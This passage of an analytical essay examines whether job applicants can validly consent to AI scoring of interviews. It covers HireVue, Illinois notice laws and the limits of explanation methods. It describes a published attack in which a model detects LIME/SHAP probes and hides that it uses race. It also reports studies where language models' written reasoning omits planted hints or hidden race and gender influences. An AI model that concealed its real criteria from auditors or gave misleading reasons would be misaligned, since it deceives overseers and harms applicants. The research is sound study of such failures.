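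HireVue designed the process, but the duties under the Act fall on employers. According to the guide, employers also usually bear ultimate responsibility for hiring decisions under employment law in general. So a hotel chain has to explain the workings of a model it didn't build and can't inspect. HireVue gives its customers the rating scales, definitions of the competencies, and the results of tests for group differences. These documents should help an employer describe the targets and the rubric, but they don't contain the scoring rule in words.

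The consent statement seems less adequate if the criteria are material facts, as premise 2 holds, because none of its six topics is a list of what raises or lowers a score. If every criterion were material, no applicant who ticked HireVue's box would have given valid consent. But under the tests that courts use, the material facts are those that would matter to an applicant's decision. HireVue's opt-out makes that decision a fairly specific choice between the model and a recruiter, so she most needs to know how the two differ.

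The company could tell her more about that question than its list of topics suggests, even without knowing all the criteria. The average correlation of 0.69 between the models and human experts suggests that choosing a recruiter over the model would often change her result, even though HireVue says that recruiters use the same rating scales for applicants who opt out. An employer could tell her that the model and a trained person agree broadly but not closely, and that a recruiter might take her expression or tone into account, which the model can't do. She might then prefer the recruiter if she smiles a lot and speaks warmly, or the model if she worries about the impression she makes on camera.

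HireVue also offers information that comes too late to affect consent, which applicants give before answering the first question. Its *AI Readiness Guide* promises every applicant a feedback report after the assessment. But according to the company's 2025 statement, employers can turn the report off, although HireVue recommends leaving it on. Employers can also turn off a feature called the "Evaluation Transparency Screen".

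### Two years without a report

The legislature later added a duty to report on race. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *HB0053*, an employer that "relies solely upon" an AI analysis of a video interview to decide who gets an in-person interview must record the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't get one, and of those it hires. It must send the data to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by 31 December each year. By the following July, the department must tell the governor and the legislature whether the data show racial bias in the use of AI.

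The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity has had no data to analyse for at least two years. Its director, Kristin Richards, told legislators in June 2024 that it had received none for the year ending in November 2023 (Richards, 2024). The department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) gave the same result for the year ending in November 2024. Its *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) followed in June 2026, but the catalogue entry describes the employers' duty without mentioning whether any of them reported.

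One explanation is that employers are ignoring the law. The section that created the duty includes no penalty for failing to report, and the department would have to find out for itself which employers should have reported.

Another is that almost no employer thinks it relies solely on AI. HireVue repeatedly tells customers that they make the final decision and that scores are only one input. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an employer is relying solely on the scores. An older HireVue help page divides applicants into three coloured bands by percentile, with the bottom third in red, and says customers often use "automated actions" to advance or reject people according to their scores.

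Suppose that 300 people apply, the system automatically rejects the 100 in the red band, and a recruiter watches the other 200 interviews and picks 20 people to meet. Those 100 are rejected on their scores alone, without anyone watching their answers. But the employer could say that it did not rely solely on AI, because a recruiter helped choose the 20. The employer would have to report if the Act's test applies to each applicant, but not if it applies to the hiring process as a whole.

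Employers have other ways to fall outside the duty. A typical HireVue assessment combines four to six video questions with two or three games, so an employer that used the combined result would not be relying solely on analysis of the video. If the next stage was a video call, an employer might also argue that it was not selecting anyone for an "in-person interview".

We can therefore infer very little from the zeros about how many Illinois employers let a model reject people, and nothing about whether those models are biased. The zeros do mean that the state has produced no pass rates that an applicant could consult before she consented. Pass rates wouldn't reveal a model's criteria, but she could learn from them if people like her tended to do badly.

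### Notice without consent

Illinois took a different approach in an amendment to its Human Rights Act, signed in August 2024. Since January 2026, the amendment has required employers to notify workers and applicants, but not to get their consent, when using AI in decisions about recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and several other matters. The law firm Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that employers also may not use AI in a way that results in discrimination, or use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group.

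This law supplies two of the things missing from the Video Interview Act, a definition of artificial intelligence and remedies. It defines artificial intelligence very broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. According to Kays (2026) in *Cracking the Code*, the remedies include damages, back pay and lawyers' fees, and applicants can file a charge with the state and then sue.

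An applicant can stop an employer from using AI on her recorded interview by withholding consent. If the same employer uses AI to screen her CV, the amendment requires it to notify her but doesn't let her refuse. The argument that consent to unwritten criteria is invalid doesn't apply to the CV screening, because the amendment doesn't require her consent. She could still complain that the model discriminated against her, or that the employer didn't notify her.

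The amendment doesn't specify what the notice must contain. Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* points out that the legislature left this to the state's Department of Human Rights. The department published its proposal in May 2026. Under the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), each notice would have had to include:

- the AI system's developer, and its product name and vendor if it has them
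- the decision it influences, such as hiring or discipline
- its purpose, including the categories of personal information it collects or processes
- the types of job for which the employer will use it
- someone to contact with questions
- the right to ask for a reasonable accommodation, and how to do so

Applicants would have received this information in plain language in the job advert, before they applied. Employers would have had to keep their notices and records of their AI use for three years. The proposal also listed analysis of "facial expression, word choice, or voice" in interviews or transcripts as a use that generally requires notice, so employers could not have avoided the rules by scoring only text.

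An applicant who had done badly on HireVue assessments for two employers would have known from the product's name, before applying to a third, that she might face the same model again. An applicant with a stammer could have used the contact details to ask whether the software penalised repeated words, though the proposal didn't require that anyone be able to answer.

The list did not include the criteria. The closest item was the system's purpose, and one of the department's examples of a purpose was to "score resumes relative to preset criteria". An employer could have used that wording without naming any of the criteria. The proposal also said the purpose section did not require employers to reveal a trade secret or create a security risk. This exemption would have protected criteria that a company knows and wants to keep secret. Employers wouldn't have needed it for unwritten criteria,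 because the proposal did not require them to find out what their models score highly.

The rules did not take effect. On 2 June 2026, less than three weeks after publishing them, the department postponed the rulemaking and cancelled a public hearing planned for 10 June. According to Seyfarth, it gave no new timetable and said only that it needed to keep working with other state agencies. The law firm Kilpatrick reported in an update to its *Illinois Department of Human Rights Issues Proposed Rules on AI Notice Requirements* (2026) that the department would still accept comments on the withdrawn rules. The department does not appear to have issued a replacement. Employers still have to give notice under the amendment, but until the department settles what a notice must contain, an employer could plausibly claim to have complied by telling applicants that it uses AI in hiring.

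## Whether explanation methods can state what a scoring model rewards

Illinois employers can give notice without mentioning any criteria. Suppose one wanted to tell applicants what its model rewards. According to premise 3 it couldn't, because nobody can state a learned evaluator's criteria accurately. HireVue's model outputs a score and no reasons, so the employer would have to rely on methods for explaining models after training.

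### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a score is faithful if it names what produced the score, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An applicant might read that she did well because she gave clear examples of adapting to change, which is plausible whether or not the examples affected her score. The explanation that she did well because she rarely said "basically" would seem absurd to her, but it might be faithful.

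*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives engineers a way to check whether an explanation is faithful. The explanation must predict what will happen to the output when someone changes the input. The changes must also be of a kind the model's training covered, since a model's response to a garbled answer may reveal little about how it treats normal ones.

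By that standard, some of HireVue's explanations are only plausible. HireVue says that explaining a score essentially means describing the competency and the level the applicant reached. An applicant who is told that she reached a high level of adaptability, and what that level means, learns something about the rating scale, but she would read the same description if the model had responded mainly to the length of her answers.

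HireVue's tests with deleted phrases are better evidence. Its engineers found that "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" had large effects in the adaptability model, and the company concluded that its models fit the rating scales well. The phrases do seem to affect the score, but the tests don't show that this is because they are about adaptability. "Handle change very easily" also sounds confident, and a model that rewarded confidence would respond to it too. The engineers could check this by scoring an equally confident sentence about something else.

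### One applicant's score and the rule for everyone

Researchers call an explanation of a single output "local" and an explanation of the model's general behaviour "global". An applicant who wants to appeal her score needs a local explanation, for example, that her story about a cancelled flight added 0.3 to it. An applicant deciding whether to consent needs a global explanation before the interview, because she has not yet recorded any answers to score.

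An employer could try to build a global account by averaging local ones, but averages can hide opposite effects. Suppose that long sentences raise the score by 0.3 for half of the applicants and lower it by 0.3 for the other half. The average effect is zero, so sentence length appears not to matter. If the employer ignores the signs and averages only the sizes, it gets 0.3, which indicates that sentence length matters but not whether an applicant should write long sentences. To be useful, the notice would have to explain which applicants long sentences help and which they hurt.

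### Three ways to explain a score

The simplest method is to remove part of the input and measure how the score changes. If an answer scores 3.8, and 3.5 without its second sentence, the sentence has an effect of 0.3. HireVue explains that it removes phrases and sentences because its model processes each word in context, so the effect of a single word such as "team" would be hard to interpret. Deleting a sentence also shortens the answer, so if the model gives longer answers higher scores, every sentence will seem to help, whatever its content. Engineers can reduce this problem by replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length.

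Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. To calculate them for an interview answer, an engineer starts with all the phrases removed and adds them back one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. She repeats this for every possible order, and each phrase's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score. The values add up to the difference between the score for the full answer and the score for the empty one. Ten phrases can be added back in 3,628,800 orders, so engineers use software such as SHAP to estimate the values.

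The third method is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the scores of the original. An engineer might look for a weighted sum of five named features that comes as close as possible to the model's scores for 10,000 past answers. This would be a global surrogate. A popular program called LIME makes local ones. It alters a single input many times, has the original model score each altered copy, and fits a simple rule by minimising:

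Σ (closeness to the original input × (model's score − simple rule's score)²) + complexity of the simple rule

The first term makes the rule match the model, especially on copies that resemble the original input. The second keeps the rule short enough to read.

### When either of two phrases is enough

Suppose a model passes any answer containing "handle change" or "deal with challenges", and fails all others. An applicant's answer uses both phrases and passes. If an engineer removes either phrase, the answer still passes because it contains the other. Testing the phrases one at a time therefore gives each an effect of zero, even though removing both would make the answer fail.

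Shapley values give a different answer. There are two orders in which to add the phrases. Whichever phrase comes first changes a fail to a pass, and the other then adds nothing. With a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, each phrase gets:

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

This seems more sensible, since both phrases now get some credit. But if the model requires both phrases for a pass, each again gets a half, because whichever comes first adds nothing and the second changes a fail to a pass.

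| | Either phrase is enough | Both phrases are required |
|---|---|---|
| Result with neither phrase | Fail | Fail |
| Result with one phrase | Pass | Fail |
| Result with both phrases | Pass | Pass |
| Effect of removing one phrase when both are present | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each phrase | ½ | ½ |

An applicant who read that each phrase was worth a half couldn't tell whether she needed one phrase or both. The removal test distinguishes these two rules, but it can't distinguish a rule that requires only one of the phrases from a rule that ignores both and passes her for some other reason. Both methods' results are correct, but they measure different things. The removal test measures what would have happened if she had left a phrase out, while Shapley values divide the credit between the phrases.

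Tests of faithfulness can disagree about this example too. Suppose the explanation is that the applicant passed because she said "handle change". One common test keeps only that phrase, and the explanation gets a perfect score because she still passes. Another test deletes the phrase and keeps the rest. She passes again, so the explanation gets the worst possible score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation should tell its reader, and that this decision should depend on how people will use the explanation.

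A consent notice is meant for an applicant who hasn't answered yet. She would want to know what is enough to pass and what is required. An honest employer could write, "Answers that mention handling change or dealing with challenges pass. Mentioning both is no better than mentioning one." That is short, accurate and easy to act on. An engineer could find this out by scoring only four versions of an answer (with both phrases, with neither, and with each one alone). With 20 phrases that might interact, the engineer would have to score 2²⁰ versions, or just over a million, and the results might not fit in a sentence.

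### A written rule that matches the model 95% of the time

An employer might instead fit and publish a global surrogate, a simpler rule that approximates the model's decisions. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and the model advances 100 of them. The employer writes a one-page rule and finds that it gives the same result as the model for 950 of the applicants. It could truthfully tell future applicants that the written rule is 95% accurate.

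The other 50 applicants could all be people the model advanced and the written rule would have rejected, which would make the rule wrong about half of the successful applicants. If the rule also advances exactly 100 people, then only the model advances 25 of the 50 and only the rule advances the other 25, so the rule is wrong about a quarter of the successful applicants. For comparison, a rule that rejected everybody would agree with the model 90% of the time.

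The employer should therefore report how many of the 100 successful applicants the rule would have advanced, and check who the exceptions are. If most of the exceptions speak English as a second language, the rule may be a poor guide for that group even if it is a good one for everyone else.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) measured how well readable rules can match a scoring model. They used essays by American schoolchildren, about 12,700 for each of three writing prompts. For each prompt, they trained one model to score expression and another to score conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. Then they described each essay by 61 features, including vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation errors, and tried to reproduce the models' scores from those features alone.

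A weighted sum of six readable groups of features, such as "cohesion" and "grammar/mechanics", reproduced between 33% and 57% of the variation in the models' scores. A random forest, a different kind of surrogate, reproduced between 81% and 95%, even on essays held back from fitting. Unlike the gap between HireVue's models and its human raters, the variation these surrogates didn't reproduce can't include disagreement among raters, because they were fitted to a model's scores and not people's.

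Nobody can read a random forest. This one averaged 100 decision trees, each up to ten questions deep. A tree of that depth can have 1,024 endpoints, so the forest could have more than 100,000. Although the forest was itself meant to be an explanation, Hemenway and Wolfe had to use SHAP to find out which features mattered in it.

Still, the result is some evidence against a strict version of premise 3, because features that people can name were enough to reproduce most of what the essay models did. The models could have used other features that correlate with these, though, and some of the names were misleading. The software labelled one feature "average word frequency", but it was a function of word length. An employer that copied that label into a notice would tell applicants to use common words when it should have told them about short ones.

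The features also raise some doubt about whether the conventions models measured conventions. Features that the researchers had linked to the conventions rubric made up only 12% to 18% of the importance of the top 15 features in those models. In the expression models, features linked to the expression rubric made up 90% to 95%. The two kinds of model also shared most of their top 20 features. A student who had read the conventions rubric might have expected her grammar to count for more than it did. But a single researcher decided which features matched the rubric, and the software's grammar checks were crude, so the low figure may partly reflect poor measurement of grammar.

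### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Much of the pessimism about explanation methods goes back to work published between 2019 and 2022. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their 11 most important words. The researchers also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

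Requiring the same word in the same position is a strict test. LIME and SHAP also agreed closely about images when the features were whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Explanations based on phrases or topics may therefore be steadier than those based on single words, although the study didn't test this.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these methods fail when people use them to answer questions they weren't designed for. The two-phrase example fits that diagnosis and suggests that some of the disagreement would disappear if engineers specified what they wanted to know. But the kind of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied one method, SHAP, to different kinds of model that made the same predictions, and the explanations still differed. An employer that switched to a different kind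 of model might therefore need to rewrite its notice, even if every applicant's result stayed the same.

A company can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a model that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race. LIME and SHAP work by altering inputs, and the altered copies often look unlike real cases, so the researchers added a second model to detect the copies. The system used race for real defendants and an invented, irrelevant feature when it detected a copy. LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

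HireVue's engineers have no reason to deceive themselves in this way. The attack is a bigger problem for an outside auditor who can query a vendor's model but can't inspect it. It also shows why Madsen and colleagues insist on changing inputs only in ways the training covered, because a model can respond strangely to unusual inputs even if nobody designed it to. Removing a whole sentence from a transcript usually leaves something a person might have said, but removing a phrase from the middle of a sentence often doesn't.

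### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their main theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the amounts it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, the amount assigned to each feature depends only on that feature's effect.

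Suppose SHAP assigns +0.3 to the length of an applicant's answer, and she wants to know whether a slightly longer answer would have scored higher. The theorem implies that, if the model is sufficiently flexible, that number alone can't help her do better than guessing. Some models that produce the +0.3 would give the longer answer a higher score, some a lower score, and others the same score. A value of zero is no more informative, since the model may still respond strongly to length. The table of the two phrases gives a small example of this problem, with different rules producing identical Shapley values.

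Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst case may not be typical. They trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and used SHAP to predict whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The predictions were close to random guessing. Some simpler methods did better on data in tables, but none did clearly better than guessing on images.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar weakness inside a language model. The researchers changed 116 of the model's internal features and measured the effects. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered correlated only weakly with the measured effects (about 0.26 to 0.28), and its estimates of direction had no reliable relationship with them. The study did not test features of interview answers, but direction is the first thing an applicant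 would want to know. Telling her that length matters is of little use if the employer can't say whether to write more or less.

The theorem makes an exception for simple models such as weighted sums. The exception covers HireVue's final stage, which is a weighted sum, but not the language model that supplies the 768 numbers it adds up. Engineers could therefore explain an applicant's score in terms of those numbers, which mean nothing to her, but not in terms of her words.

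Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, add a theorem about what happens when a company trains its model again. They consider features that go together, as length and detail do in interview answers. If training can produce equally good models that rank two such features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It reflects how the particular model works.
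- It stays the same after retraining.
- It puts every feature in order.

The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it by computer. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in at least 68%. In their example, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model on the same data can change which of the two ranks as more important, and therefore the main reason the lender gives a rejected customer.

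Their proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average each feature's SHAP values across them, and report a tie between features that the averages can't separate. An employer that did this could tell applicants that long, detailed answers tend to score well, without claiming to know whether length or detail matters more. That would be enough for most applicants, but not for someone who talks at length without giving details. The averages also describe the whole set of models, so they may not describe the one that scores her.

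The theorem is a limited obstacle to consent, because an employer only needs an accurate description of the model that will score this year's applicants, and the theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of a single model. The employer would have to check the description again after each update, which in HireVue's case means about once a year.

### Testing one criterion at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then testing it directly by running the model many times. The padding test for length works this way. Their theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it only limits what people can infer from the amounts that methods such as SHAP assign to each feature.

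An employer could use the results of such a test to write a notice that is global and available in advance. It might read: "We added three sentences of padding to 1,000 past answers. The score rose for 700, fell for 100 and stayed the same for 200." These figures are invented, but any vendor could produce real ones. The notice includes the exceptions that an average would leave out, and applicants can understand it without knowing regression. The older methods can also suggest what to test, and HireVue's list of influential phrases would be a good place to start.

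The main limitation is that people can only test features they think of. An engineer who tests for length, confidence and regional phrases may never think to test whether applicants say "I" or "we". Features can also interact in ways that testing one at a time misses. No finite list of tests can show that nothing else affects the score.

Premise 3 is therefore false of criteria that someone has thought to test, and probably true of the complete list. The argument against consent depends on its being true of the material criteria. An employer can't be certain that it has found all of those, but it can estimate how much it has missed. If a simple rule built from the tested features reproduces 60% of the variation in the model's scores, up to 40% depends on something else, possibly other features or more complicated effects of the same ones. The employer can include that figure in the notice,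 so that an applicant would know some of the criteria and have a rough idea of how much of the scoring remains unexplained.

### Models simple enough to publish

One reply to premise 3 is that employers don't have to use a model they can't explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Slack and colleagues summarise her objection as being that explanations added afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and that they present correlations rather than the original computation. If the scoring rule were five questions with points for each, an employer could print the rule itself on the consent screen, so what applicants read would be accurate by definition.

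The usual worry is that such a model would be less accurate. The best recent evidence for text comes from short exam answers. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, built a system called AnalyticScore that marks answers of one to five sentences in three steps:

1. A language model reads students' answers to a question and extracts 15 statements that an answer might contain, such as that pandas eat bamboo.
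2. A language model labels each answer 2, 1 or 0 for each statement, according to whether it contains a direct paraphrase, a partial one or none.
3. A formula adds up the weights for those labels and converts the total into a mark.

Anyone can do the third step by hand. If a student thinks the system missed something she wrote, a teacher can change the label and work out the new mark.

On ten questions in science and reading, AnalyticScore's average agreement with human markers was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best opaque model reached 0.78, and two human markers agreed with each other at 0.88. AnalyticScore, which uses a readable formula, was thus 0.06 below the best opaque model, a smaller gap than the 0.10 between that model and human markers. AnalyticScore's gap ranged from about 0.04 in science to 0.09 in literature. Adoption has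 still been slow. In a 2023 US government competition to mark maths answers automatically, several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability.

Interviews may be harder because people can show adaptability by talking about almost anything, whereas an exam question about pandas has a fairly fixed set of correct points. No equivalent comparison seems to exist for job interviews. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) describes a system for competitive selection interviews in which separate language-model agents score each criterion. It was as reliable as human experts and did better than smaller models trained on rated examples, but the researchers acknowledged that a "black box" scorer was still a barrier to trust. Breaking a score into named criteria makes it easier to read but doesn't reveal how the model judges each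 one. HireVue's scores, however, predict job performance only modestly, so an employer might not lose much by switching to a simpler model, though it would have to test both to find out.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tried to make a whole language model interpretable by design. They labelled their training data with more than 33,000 concepts and built the model, Steerling-8B, so that its outputs are sums of contributions from concepts, plus a separately reported remainder. They also trained it on text with missing words, so that removing a word to test its effect doesn't produce unfamiliar input. On average, its benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B is a general language model, and nobody appears to have tested it on interviews, but the result weakens the assumption that an interpretable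 model must be far less capable.

All of these proposals depend on what goes into the formula. If HireVue published its regression with all 768 weights, applicants would have the exact formula but would still not know what it rewards. Most people would not count that as stating the criteria. If the company gave each of the 768 numbers a name, such as "optimism", the formula would look much better, but its value would depend on whether the names were accurate. Madsen and colleagues describe a problem called concept leakage, in which a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The formula would correctly show how much that variable added to a score, but readers would misunderstand why.

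AnalyticScore's inputs are easier to check, because a person can read an answer and decide whether it mentions bamboo. In a test with seven human annotators, the best version of the labelling model agreed with them well overall in each subject. Agreement was much weaker on partial paraphrases. The annotators rarely identified these, and the researchers thought the instructions had defined them too loosely. A student who had the complete formula would know how many points a partial paraphrase was worth, but might have to guess what the model would accept as one.

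## Whether a language model's stated reasons match its criteria

Unlike HireVue's regression, a language model can answer questions. An employer that uses one to grade interviews could ask it what it rewards and paste the reply into the consent notice. The reply would be in plain English and might mention things the rubric leaves out. If such replies were accurate, premise 3 would be false for many of the newest evaluators, and employers could fix their notices at almost no cost.

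### Why the reply is another output

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it converts the text so far into lists of numbers called activations, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model gives an applicant's answer a score of 4. If the employer asks why, the model runs the same kind of calculation on the text so far, which now includes the 4 and the question, and outputs a likely reply.

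The second calculation can use some of the activations from the first, so the reply could reflect what produced the score. But ordinary training mostly rewards replies that people rate highly and doesn't compare them with the calculation that produced the score. If an engineer changed the 4 to a 2 before asking for an explanation, the model could explain the 2 just as fluently.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There is more reason to trust this than an explanation produced afterwards, because the score depends partly on it. But as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model may need its written reasoning to solve a task and still be influenced by things the reasoning leaves out.

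### Planted hints

Researchers can check a model's written reasoning by planting an influence on its answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with public weights.

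Young tested models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not have noticeably higher rates.

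These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's possible explanations are more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a looser standard for acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same responses raised his overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Acknowledgment rates also varied widely by type of hint, from 79.4% for the stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. An employer therefore can't apply a figure from one of these experiments to interview scores.

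The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An applicant who asked for an explanation would normally receive something like the final answer, so an employer that wanted to be open with her would have to keep the reasoning too.

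*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual reading of these experiments, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might tip a model towards answer B, and the model might then work through steps that do lead it to B. The written reasoning would report those steps accurately but omit the professor's opinion. This is a reasonable defence of written reasoning as a partial record, but an applicant who wants to know what could change her score also needs to know about influences like the professor's opinion.

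### Race and gender in simulated hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for hidden influences in a more realistic task. They took real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked language models whether the employer should offer an interview. Each prompt included a warning against bias. With short prompts, the models treated the groups almost identically.

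The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in the interview rates, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had another model review it, and neither method found race or gender given as a reason. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the reasoning mentioned either one. Some of those decisions may have been so close that any new name would have changed them, but random changes would have favoured each group about equally.

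Removing names wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers took identifying details out of the résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, some models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college's name can also suggest other things, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred the applicants' race.

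Better evidence came from editing the models' activations. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios and calculated its average activations for Black and white people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

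If one group's average position is 6 and the other's is 2, the edit puts every applicant at 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this at every layer, for gender as well as race, in four models with public weights. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked for the colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction without using them, which suggests that inferred race caused much of that gap. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

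Engineers can therefore find and weaken a criterion that a model's reasoning never mentions, but they need access to the model's activations, which an employer renting a commercial model usually doesn't have. When engineers can remove a criterion's influence, doing so is better than disclosing it. An employer that told applicants about a 12-point racial gap would be giving them more honest notice, but it would still be discriminating.

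### Searching for influences nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks knew to look for race and gender, while Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for less obvious influences. They had a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest features that might affect decisions. For each feature, their software wrote versions of the applications with and without it, and the model under test decided on both.

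Suppose the feature is formal wording and the software tests it on 1,000 applications. The decision stays the same for 920 of them. In 60 cases only the formal version succeeds, and in 20 only the informal one does. Formal wording has raised the success rate by:

(60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points

If wording made no difference, the 80 changed decisions should split roughly evenly. A standard statistical test measures how uneven the split is:

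(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

For a single feature, a result above about 3.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But someone who tests 50 features will probably get a few such results by chance, so the researchers divide the 5% by the number of features. With 50 features, the result has to exceed about 10.8, and 20 is still well above that.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported an influence as hidden if it passed the statistical test and was cited in the models' reasoning in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had changed. In hiring, they found a hidden influence favouring women in five models, and one favouring applicants with names associated with Black Americans in five. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the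 job description didn't mention a language. In loan decisions, two models favoured applications written in a formal tone.

Gaps this small take many comparisons to measure reliably. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit that compared men with women using 48,048 pairs of résumés per model. An employer with 200 past applications could easily miss a gap of 3 points.

The models' reasoning did reveal some influences. For example, it often discussed an applicant's international experience and how close she lived to the job. Models also differed in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, the researchers also counted mentions that dismissed the feature. On loan applications, Grok's reasoning sometimes described demographic details as irrelevant. An applicant who read that would learn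 that the model had registered her background, but could be misled about whether it affected the decision.

### A preference for the model's own writing

Language models also tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports evidence of this in résumé screening. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread, and tested whether models preferred their own versions of them to equivalent versions by humans or other models. Panickssery and colleagues, among other researchers, had already found the tendency in other settings.

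Self-preference is a good example of an unwritten criterion that applicants would want to know about. Few employers would write in a rubric that a résumé should sound like their screening software. An applicant who knew about this preference could have the same model rewrite her résumé, and one who wrote her own might reasonably object to losing points for it. Self-preference probably matters less in a spoken interview, unless applicants read out answers that a model wrote.

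A model's preference for its own writing would also be easy to miss in its stated reasons. The stated reason might be that one résumé was clearer and better organised than another, which could be true, since models often write clearly. To find out whether clarity was the whole reason, an employer would need pairs of résumés that human readers considered equally clear, one written by the scoring model and one by a person. If the model still favoured its own version, something besides clarity was affecting the score.

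### Training models to report their weights

The best evidence that models can describe their own criteria comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose the criteria. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. They gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the options. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat, and his attributes included ceiling height and natural light. Each character always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

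They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. Then they had the models make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights the models were applying, as researchers do with managers in policy capturing. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

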